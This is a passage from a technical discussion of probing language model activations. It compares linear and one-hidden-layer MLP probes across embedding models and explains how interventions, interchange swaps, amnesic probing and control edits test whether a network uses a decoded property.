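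The table shows the gain in kappa from replacing linear regression with an MLP that has one hidden layer:

| Embedding model | Activations (d) | Gain on the random split | Gain on new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0.3B | 768 | −0.244 | −0.194 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.016 | −0.016 |
| E5-Large 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.054 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.005 | −0.014 |
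| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.049 | 0.135 |

The MLP did better on six of the seven models when the test essays came from familiar collections, but on only three when they came from new ones. Each collection has its own language, essay topics and mix of levels, so a probe can do well on essays from familiar collections by recognising the collection and guessing its typical level.

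The large gain for Qwen3 8B may reflect a weak linear baseline. The random split left about 4,800 training essays for a linear probe with 4,097 parameters, and lightly penalised regression performs worst when these two numbers are close. On new collections, linear regression on this model scored 0.377, logistic regression 0.447 and the MLP 0.512, so using logistic regression as the baseline removes more than half of the apparent gain. These scores are for each probe's best layer, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found that the ranking of probes on new collections changed from layer to layer.

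### Interventions on the activations

A gain that passes all these checks still does not show that the network uses the property in the form the probe decodes. If the network does use it in that form, editing the activations to change the probe's prediction should change the network's output accordingly.

A linear probe gives the same edit direction for every input. *MetaOthello* (2026), like Nanda and colleagues, adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to the activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calculates the smallest edit that changes the probe's output by a chosen amount δ. For a single score, this edit is δw/‖w‖². The paper's main finding is that probes without regularisation favour directions that fail under intervention.

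The earlier example with two activations of typical sizes 1 and 0.1 suggests why. The lightly penalised probe had weights of about (1, 1), so raising its output by 1 changes both activations by 0.5, five times the typical size of the smaller one. The heavily penalised probe had weights of (0.91, 0.09), so the same increase changes the activations by about 1.09 and 0.11, close to their typical sizes. An edit that pushes activations far outside their normal range can fail even if the network uses the property.

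A nonlinear probe has no single weight vector, and the direction that changes its output varies by input. The usual way to edit activations with such a probe is gradient descent, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues used to edit Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that this method works with any differentiable probe but offers fewer guarantees against damage to other properties.

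The two-sign problem shows what can go wrong. The probe with two ReLU units computes the absolute value of the sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold of 1. If gradient descent starts from the input (1, 1), the probe's output flips just past (0.5, 0.5). A network that multiplies the two activations would get about 0.25 there, which is still positive, so it would behave as if the signs agreed. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the property. The probe is accurate on real inputs, but its gradient does not point towards an input whose signs really differ, such as (1, −1), which is almost three times as far from (1, 1) as the point where the probe flips.

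An interchange intervention avoids unrealistic edits by taking the new values from another input. *Pretty Linear Liars* does this for a person's birth year in Llama-2-7B. It replaces the activations' component along the probe's direction with the same component for a different person, then checks whether the predicted decade moves towards that person's. For a nonlinear code, the researcher would need to swap every direction the code involves, such as both coordinates of a circle. Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap from the effects of the swaps, and the paper uses it as the reference for judging probes.

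Researchers can also remove a property from the activations and measure how much the model's predictions suffer. Amnesic probing does this by training a linear probe, deleting its direction from the activations, and repeating until no linear probe can predict the property. Davies and Khakzar report that linear probes could often recover the deleted property from later layers, which they interpret as evidence that the network had also encoded it nonlinearly. Later layers may also have recomputed the property from other information, such as the identity of the word. Kernel versions of this method exist for nonlinear codes, but the more thoroughly an edit removes a property, the more it tends to damage the rest of the representation.

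The edits therefore need controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. For a nonlinear probe, the random edits should be as large as the real ones, because any large enough change will disturb the network's output. A change in the probe's answer is not evidence that the network uses the property, because gradient descent runs until that answer changes. The relevant test compares the network's output after the edit with its output on real inputs that have the target property.
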